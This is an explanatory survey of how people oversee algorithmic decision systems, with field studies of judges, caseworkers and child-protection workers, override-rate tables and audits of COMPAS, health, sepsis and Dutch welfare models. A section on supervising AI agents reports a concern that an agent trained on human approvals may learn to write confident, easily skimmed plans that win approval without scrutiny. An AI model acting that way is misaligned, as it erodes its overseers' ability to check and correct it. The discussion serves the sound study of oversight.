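Even if two reviewers worked independently, the result would depend on how the office combined their decisions. Take the caseworker from the break-even calculation, who overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, and suppose that a colleague does the same. They review 10,000 claims from a system that is 95% accurate:

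| Rule | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| One caseworker | 300 | 475 | 93.3% |
| Two caseworkers, either can override | 420 | 926 | 89.9% |
| Two caseworkers, both must agree to override | 180 | 24 | 96.6% |

If either person can override, the office catches the most errors but ends up with the lowest accuracy. Requiring both to agree on an override protects correct outputs but leaves nearly two thirds of the errors in place, which may be unacceptable if those errors are wrongful suspensions. In practice, both caseworkers would see the same score and the second might see the first one's decision, so their mistakes would overlap and the benefit would shrink.

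An office could save staff time by using a second reviewer only for selected cases. Xu and colleagues suggest asking for another opinion when the AI's advice has greatly changed someone's initial assessment. They did not test this, but it would have applied to the heart-sound participants who abandoned correct answers. The office would have to record initial assessments, which is a reason to have people decide before they see the AI's advice, even if doing so does not improve their decisions.

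### Proposals for people who supervise AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files, sending messages and changing records, with little human direction. Its supervisor may have to approve dozens of actions instead of one recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who approve one request after another stop reading the requests closely and gradually lose the skills they need to judge them, as Bainbridge warned. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim and approve without much thought.

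Their position paper collects remedies from earlier research and adds some new ones. Several have had tests, though with single recommendations or simulated aircraft instead of AI agents:

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record a decision before seeing the agent's | Reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but did not help in the heart-sound trial |
| Alternate between automated and manual work | People detected more automation failures after ten minutes of manual control in a 1996 flight simulation |
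| Train people to evaluate output critically | Fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors in simulated flights |
| Reward careful oversight instead of speed | Accountability for accuracy reduced errors in simulated flights |
| Add a second reviewer for important actions | Two-person crews did no better than individuals |
| Plant known errors and see whether the reviewer catches them | Yin and colleagues' proof supports paying bonuses for catching them, but is not an experiment |
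| Track whether reviewers stop asking for information as the stakes rise | A new proposal, not yet tested |
| Track whether the agent's style changes as its supervisor tires | A new proposal, not yet tested |

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, limits on what an agent may do without approval, and automatic checks of anything that does not need human judgment. They want organisations to combine several measures, and point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors do not depend on the supervisor's judgment at that moment. The heart-sound trial showed that deciding before seeing the system's answer still relies on that judgment.

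Deciding first is also harder to apply when the system is an agent. A caseworker can read one file and write down a decision before seeing the score. If he did the same for every step of an agent's work, he would be doing most of the task himself, and the office would lose the time it hoped to save. He could instead decide first on a few consequential steps, such as stopping a payment, and leave the rest to automatic checks.

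Planted errors would be easier to introduce. The office could add a few fictitious claims with wrong flags to each caseworker's queue and give anyone who missed several of them a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results in performance reviews. Caseworkers who expected this might start overriding more flags to be safe, so the office would also have to count the correct flags they rejected.

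## Field studies of professionals who use algorithmic recommendations

Researchers who plant wrong advice in an experiment know which answers are right. The records of a court or a welfare agency contain only what the system recommended, what the operator decided and part of what happened afterwards, not what the operator would have decided without the recommendation. Every field study therefore needs similar cases in which operators saw a different recommendation or none, and researchers have found such cases in several ways.

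### A score cut-off in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score to help sentence people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The sentencing guidelines recommended diversion, a punishment other than jail or prison, for people who scored below a certain number. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used a regression discontinuity design to compare defendants whose risk scores were just below the cut-off for recommending diversion with those just above it. The two groups are nearly alike, but only the lower-scoring group gets the recommendation, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cut-off probably comes from the recommendation. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still diverted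 fewer than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended it.

A cut-off shows the effect only on people near it. To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences for eligible defendants with the change for defendants the policy did not cover. Sentences shifted from people with low scores to people with high scores, but total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seem to have used the scores less over time.

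Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed it, the increase would have been 15 points. Judging these decisions only by how well they predicted crime would make many of the overrides look like mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research, including the New York bail study, overestimated judges' errors for this reason. In the published version of their paper (2024), they calculate that always following the tool would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for the young.

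### Recommendations without new information in Kentucky

In June 2011, Kentucky judges, who already received a risk score for each defendant, also began to receive a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. The scoring method did not change. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared the change in bail decisions for these defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. In another version of the paper, the increase for cases near the cut-off is 30% to 40%.

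The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, so better predictions cannot explain the change. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislators behind it. A judge who follows advice for this reason may know exactly how reliable it is, but in the records this behavior looks the same as automation bias.

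Judges' decisions around elections offer some support for this explanation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

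Kentucky's judges often did not follow algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, even though the recommendations gave them cover from blame. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), full compliance would have raised the share of defendants released by 37 percentage points, but the actual increase was 4 points.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, for which the person pays nothing. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly chose half of the hearings and gave the commissioner the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score risk, along with a recommendation based on it. They could calculate the recommendation for the other half too, without showing it to anyone. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024),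 in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from 1,891 cases:

| Recommendation and decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, commissioner chose signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended signature bond, commissioner chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

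The commissioner's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 70% of cases when the recommendations were not shown and 75.5% when they were. On balance, the tool changed about one decision in 18, although someone who saw only the 75.5% figure might conclude that the commissioner relied on it in three quarters of cases. At one hearing that PBS Wisconsin describes, Asmus, who was presiding, called the decision "a close call" and chose to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

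To find out whether the changed decisions were better, the researchers had to deal with the selective labels problem, since nobody knows how people who faced cash bail would have behaved without it. Randomisation makes a comparison possible anyway. Suppose that each half of the trial has 1,000 cases:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, came to court | 600 | 590 |
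| Signature bond, missed court | 160 | 150 |
| Cash bail | 240 | 260 |

Because the two halves were split at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would come to court on a signature bond. If the commissioner gave signature bonds to ten fewer of these people in one half, ten more of them must have faced cash bail needlessly. If the commissioner also gave signature bonds to ten fewer people who would have missed court, he or she correctly required bail from ten more of that group. The ten extra errors and the ten avoided errors cancel out, so the error rate is the same in both halves, even though nobody knows what it is.

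In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy. They also estimated that the PSA alone would have done worse than the commissioner, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who did not need it. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, the summary of the final report, that 28% of people were arrested for new crimes with the PSA and 27% without it. The PSA also had no detectable effect on court attendance, days in jail or racial fairness.

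Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in this county, and the type of bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If the 5% estimate is right, even perfect advice about bail could not have prevented much crime.

### Which judges override well

Random assignment of cases to judges lets researchers assess the judges' overrides of algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city, where a rota gave 62 judges similar mixes of defendants. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

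A judge may override an algorithm simply because she is stricter than its designers. To separate strictness from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) there would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

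Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so how they would have behaved if released had to be estimated. Suppose that, among defendants below a given score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 15%. Extending the line suggests 16% for a judge who releases everyone. The method depends on this extension being accurate, which is more plausible where many judges already release nearly all such defendants, as they did at most scores in this city.

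On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, which is the kind of noise that formulas remove.

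The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, so they can't be used to decide who may override the algorithm. The comparison also assumes that preventing misconduct is the only legitimate aim. That assumption is fair in this city, where the law requires bail judges to consider only that aim, but it would not be in Virginia, where judges weigh culpability in sentencing.

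### Hiring tests that arrived at different times

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The companies introduced it at different locations on different dates. This staggered adoption lets researchers compare a location that has just started testing with others that have not, so they do not mistake an economy-wide change for an effect of the test.

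A hiring test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. After the test was introduced, new employees stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. However, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Angelova and colleagues take this as a sign that discretion may have reduced accuracy. Length of employment is a narrow measure of a good hire, but a manager who claimed to see something the test had missed would still have to explain why these employees left sooner.

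### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The evidence from child protection is more favourable to operators. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. The highest scores for the risk that a child will enter foster care trigger a "mandatory" investigation, which a worker can refuse only with a supervisor's approval.

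For a time, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so workers saw wrong scores. The county disclosed the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores on the screen with the scores the tool should have shown. The comparison is close to an experiment with planted errors, but the calls were real and the workers did not know that anyone was testing them.

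Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked mandatory, and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of the underestimated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. The workers therefore avoided many omission errors. There was less evidence that they resisted inflated scores below the top of the scale.

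Unlike many operators, the workers could still see the information that the fault had removed from the tool's calculation. It was in the county's records, and they had also heard the call, so they were well placed to notice a score that ignored a family's history. A bad prediction made from correct data might have been much harder to notice. The workers had also learned to read these records before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than senior workers' decisions did.

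### Racial disparity after workers' overrides

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened in Allegheny County if the tool had made the decisions alone. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculation:

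| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' decisions produced a much smaller gap than the tool's would have. The gap was almost the same before the tool arrived, so the workers mostly kept the tool from widening it. In a 2022 blog post from GroupLens, a research lab, one worker explains ignoring an old criminal record because a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The tool could not make that judgment about a particular call.

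It is unclear whether the smaller gap came with lower accuracy. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. Both figures measure accuracy against the outcomes that the tool predicts, which are only part of what workers consider.

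### A child protection trial that measured injuries

The clearest evidence that professionals can benefit from a tool comes from another American county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random set of families they could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care.

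The researchers then looked at hospital records. These include injured children whether or not the team investigated the family, so they avoid the selective labels problem. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. With the tool, teams also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children. Estimates of the effect on racial gaps in harm are much less certain because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

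Teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, so the gain did not come from following the score. Their notes suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, they could spend more time considering what had changed and whether a visit would help. A child at moderate risk can benefit more from another investigation than a child at high risk. Measuring only how closely workers followed the tool's ranking would therefore have missed its benefit. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool also did better than the tool would have done alone, although law and practice ruled out testing this directly.

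This result is compatible with the one from Dane County. The child protection score predicted harm well, and the teams had information that it did not include, such as the details of the latest allegation. In Dane County, the score predicted poorly, and the decision it informed may have had little effect on behaviour anyway.

### What a low override rate can mean

In some systems, staff rarely override the software. Spain's police use VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The Eticas Foundation's external audit of VioGén (2022) found that officers kept the automatic risk level in about 95% of cases. Poland's job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), the Panoptykon Foundation reported that staff changed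 the profile in 0.58% of cases.

| Recommendation | Share that operators overrode |
|---|---|
| Diversion from prison, Virginia | More than 50% |
| Detention, mid-Atlantic city | 54% |
| "Mandatory" investigation, Allegheny County | 34% |
| Cash bail or signature bond, Dane County | 24.5% |
| Release, mid-Atlantic city | 12% |
| Risk level, VioGén | About 5% |
| Profile of unemployed person, Poland | 0.58% |

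Low rates like these are a good reason to investigate, but they do not prove automation bias. In the notation of the break-even formula, the override rate is (1 − a)h + af, so very different offices can have the same rate. Take two invented offices that each review 10,000 decisions:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| System's accuracy | 98% | 80% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 180 of 200 | 100 of 2,000 |
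| Right outputs spoiled | 0 of 9,800 | 80 of 8,000 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Accuracy after review | 99.8% | 80.2% |

Office A's staff catch nearly every error, while Office B's staff catch almost none. To tell the two offices apart, an auditor needs to know which outputs were wrong. It also helps to know how often staff would have agreed with the system without seeing its output, which the Dane County study estimated.

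Override rates also depend on what the rules allow. Officers using VioGén can raise a risk level but not lower it, so the override rate leaves out every case in which an officer thought the level was too high. The person who reviews an output may also have entered the answers that produced it. A Polish counsellor who wanted a different profile could in principle have recorded a different answer, and the change would not have counted as an override.

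The same difficulty arises with AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. Many of the commands are harmless, and the figure does not show how many requests users had read. Use of the setting that approves everything automatically is a firmer measure, because users who turn it on are not shown the requests. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently switched from checking each step to watching for problems, which may or may not catch as much.

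### Advice that people already agree with

Operators can also show selective adherence, which means accepting recommendations that fit their existing views and dismissing those that don't. Suppose a caseworker accepts high scores for immigrants but looks for reasons to override them for everyone else. His overall override rate could be ordinary, and each acceptance would appear to have the system's support.

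*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments on whether people follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction from one of the two. In the first experiment, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result and also found selective adherence, meaning that participants followed an unfavourable prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whichever source it came from.

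The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also differ from the general public, and one experiment at an unusual moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

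Court records show patterns resembling selective adherence. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high risk scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. In Kentucky, the recommendation of leniency helped white defendants more than Black defendants with identical scores. But Albright attributes most of Kentucky's gap to differences between judges, since judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. A statewide gap can therefore grow even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

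### Resistance and workarounds

Staff who dislike a tool seldom need to refuse it openly. In *Algorithms in Practice*, Christin (2017) observed foot-dragging, gaming and open criticism among journalists and legal professionals whose managers had introduced algorithms. Foot-dragging might mean leaving a score unread. Gaming means changing the tool's inputs, or how one uses it, to get the result one already wanted.

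People can also use a tool for a purpose its designers did not intend. Virginia adopted a second risk score, for sex offenders, to allow longer sentences for those at high risk. The score never recommended shorter sentences, yet average sentences fell after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient, because they could point to it if the person offended again. Many judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have.

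Managers sometimes yield to staff and change the tool, as happened with the US immigration agency's detention tool. Otherwise, compliance tends to depend on how burdensome it is to reject a recommendation. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to drop a mandatory case, but workers still dropped a third of them. The requirement left room for workers' judgment, though it may have discouraged some correct overrides as well as some incorrect ones.

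### Skill after working with AI

Operators who rely on a system may lose the ability to override it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

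Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they started using it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The comparison was not randomised, so it does not establish that doctors lost skill within three months. The patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for, and doctors may have been busier or less attentive in the later period. Some may have become used to the highlighting and searched less actively without it, a habit that might reverse quickly. Bainbridge's warning also concerned a later generation that had never worked by hand. The hotline workers who joined after Allegheny County introduced its tool are closer to that generation. Their decisions followed the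 scores more closely than their longer-serving colleagues' did, but nobody has tested whether they would have caught the fault as often.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals develop the judgment they need for oversight partly by consulting and disagreeing with one another, and that an AI system that appears certain may discourage them from asking a colleague. In the child protection trial, by contrast, teams discussed the score as one item among others, and Grimon and Mills found that the score improved equity more in larger teams.

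## Audits of automated decision systems

An algorithmic audit is a structured test of a system's outputs, data or code against a stated standard. Most audits test a system's recommendations, while field studies examine what operators do with them. How much an auditor can find out depends on what the system's owner is willing to show.

### What an auditor can see

An auditor with no access to a decision system can still test it by posing as a member of the public. Economists tested human employers this way long before software read job applications. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 fictitious résumés, each with a typically white or typically Black name. Résumés with white names received about 50% more callbacks. Because the names were assigned at random, they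 must have caused the gap.

An auditor could test the invented benefits office by submitting copies of Ana's claim under different surnames. This would show whether the surname changes the score, but not how often the scores are right, because a fictitious claimant has no true answer to compare them with.

To calculate an error rate for each group, the auditor needs records of real cases with scores and outcomes. These records are incomplete because the office knows the outcome only for households it investigated, a limitation called the selective labels problem.

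An auditor who has the model, its code and its training data can also score the same person twice with one detail changed, see which information the developer included, and check what the label actually recorded.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known audit of records examined COMPAS, the court risk tool that predicted reoffending about as well as a group of untrained people. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the American news organisation ProPublica describe obtaining the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial, matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They treated scores of 5 or more on the scale of 1 to 10, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as predictions of reoffending.

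| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Share of rearrested people with a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who were rearrested | 63.0% | 59.1% |

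Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a score meant the same thing for both groups. The last row of the table largely supports this, since about six in ten people with a medium or high score were rearrested in both groups.

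In its response to the company, ProPublica wrote that the tool may look fair to its customers, mainly judges, but looks very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals. Judges want to know how likely a person with a given score is to reoffend, while defendants who will not reoffend want to know how likely the tool is to label them a risk anyway.

Some critics also thought that the analysis's cut-off of 5 was too low, but when ProPublica counted only high scores, the racial gap in false positives grew to three to one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in their two-year data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake barely changes the false positive rates, because they depend only on people who were not rearrested. However, the figures in the last row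 of the table are too high, because the extra reoffenders make every flag look more accurate.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings were consequences of the same arithmetic. It needs four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who are rearrested.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are rearrested.
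- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of rearrested people whom the system did not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people not rearrested whom the system flagged.

In a group of N people, pN are rearrested, and the system flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. These are the correct flags. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who are not rearrested gives

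FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Northpointe's standard requires the same PPV in both groups. If the FNR is also the same but p differs, the FPR has to differ too. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 400 |
| Rearrested and flagged | 350 | 280 |
| Not rearrested but flagged | 150 | 120 |
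| Share of flags that are right | 350 of 500 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |

A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 20%, but this would create another disparity between the groups. If the system still caught 350 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flagged only 100 people, its flags would be correct 78% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second. If the developer instead kept flags equally reliable in both groups, the system would miss 53% of reoffenders in the first group and 30% in the second. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

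In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any tool that met Northpointe's standard would have had some imbalance in error rates. The formula does not determine the size of each gap. If COMPAS had missed white reoffenders as rarely as it missed Black ones, with flags as reliable as before, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 32% instead of 23.5%. The gap would have narrowed because more white defendants were wrongly flagged, a change that few of the tool's critics had in mind.

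These base rates count arrests, so part of the difference in p may come from policing. A flag that predicts arrests equally well for both groups may not predict crime equally well.

Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept that statistics cannot settle, and suggests examining how a score affects people. Suppose a medium or high score adds six months to a sentence. Among people who would not have been rearrested, Black defendants would then serve on average 1.3 months longer than white defendants, because they are 21.4 percentage points more likely to receive such a score. Judges may find it acceptable to sentence everyone with the same score alike, but doing so would produce this disparity even if the developer did not intend it.

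### Health costs in place of illness

American health systems have used a commercial algorithm to select patients with high scores for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using records from a large teaching hospital.

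The algorithm was trained to predict the cost of a patient's future care. On that measure, it met a standard much like Northpointe's, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. But the researchers also had diagnoses and test results, which showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm predicted lower costs for Black patients and ranked them as less in need.

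Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the developer on a label that combined health and cost, the bias fell by 84%. An auditor with only the scores and the bills would have found nothing wrong. This is a more serious problem for audits than the COMPAS dispute, where both sides agreed on which outcome to count.

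### An outside test of a sepsis alarm

Researchers can also use records to check a product's accuracy. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

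The Michigan researchers' main measure was the chance that the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the threshold they tested, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

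Part of the difference may come from how each side defined sepsis and which alerts it counted as timely. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an old version. But hospitals had been using that version on patients, and a doctor reassured by the absence of an alert would have been relying on a system that gave no alert in two thirds of sepsis cases.

### Rotterdam and Sweden

From 2017 to 2021, the welfare office in the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank everyone on benefits by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated roughly the top thousand each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years asking for the system and eventually received the code, the list of 315 inputs and the model. The city refused to hand over the training data, but had accidentally left it in the source code of some charts it sent.

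With the model on their own computers, the reporters could score two copies of the data that differed only in gender, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman. The model was about 25% more likely to flag people when they were listed as women. It was more than twice as likely to flag people when a set of inputs indicated poor Dutch rather than good Dutch. When the reporters changed several traits together, a migrant mother was over five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

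A comparison of real men's and women's scores would have understated the effect of gender. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher, but changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02, because other traits that women tended to have pulled their scores down. A similar comparison would have overstated the effect of having children. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the whole dataset, but giving everyone one child enlarged that group by only 9%. Most of the gap came from other traits that parents share.

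Even with this much access, the reporters could not calculate false positive rates, because they did not have the outcomes of the investigations. A fair model would also give young people higher scores if they did break the rules more often. The evidence about accuracy comes from the city's own evaluation, which found the model 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found a violation, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases, so a 50% improvement would mean finding one in roughly 32%, and about two out of three investigations would find none. The city's code also contained a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the people flagged. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script, though it says that similar internal checks later led it to suspend the model.

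Sweden's social insurance agency gave outsiders much less access. It used a model to select parents for investigation when they claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child, and refused to disclose how the model worked because fraudsters might learn to evade it. In 2024 the same newsroom and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed data that a government inspectorate had collected for an earlier review. They found that the system wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree more often than others. The data allowed them to compare errors between groups, which was not possible in the Rotterdam audit, but without the model nobody outside the agency could find out which inputs caused the differences.

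### How Amsterdam's model changed direction

Amsterdam set out to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was to replace the caseworkers who decide which new welfare applications need an investigation. It used 15 inputs, none of them gender, nationality or age, and the city wanted it to flag fewer people and be right more often. Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and a breakdown of the results by group. For the first version of the model, the breakdown gave these figures:

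| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, since flags against them were more often mistaken. The measures conflict for the same reason as in the COMPAS dispute: investigators judged that more of the non-Dutch applications in this data deserved a closer look. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

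The developers reweighted the training data to reduce the gap. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. As a result, the model learned a weaker link between migration and error. The gap in wrongful flags almost vanished on old applications, which investigators had re-examined without consequences for the applicants. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register cited its bias analysis and listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach.

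In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. It now matched a pattern that the city had already found among its own caseworkers:

| Who selected the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals, women |
| First model, on old applications | Non-Dutch nationals, men |
| Reweighted model, on old applications | Men, with little difference by nationality |
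| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals, women |

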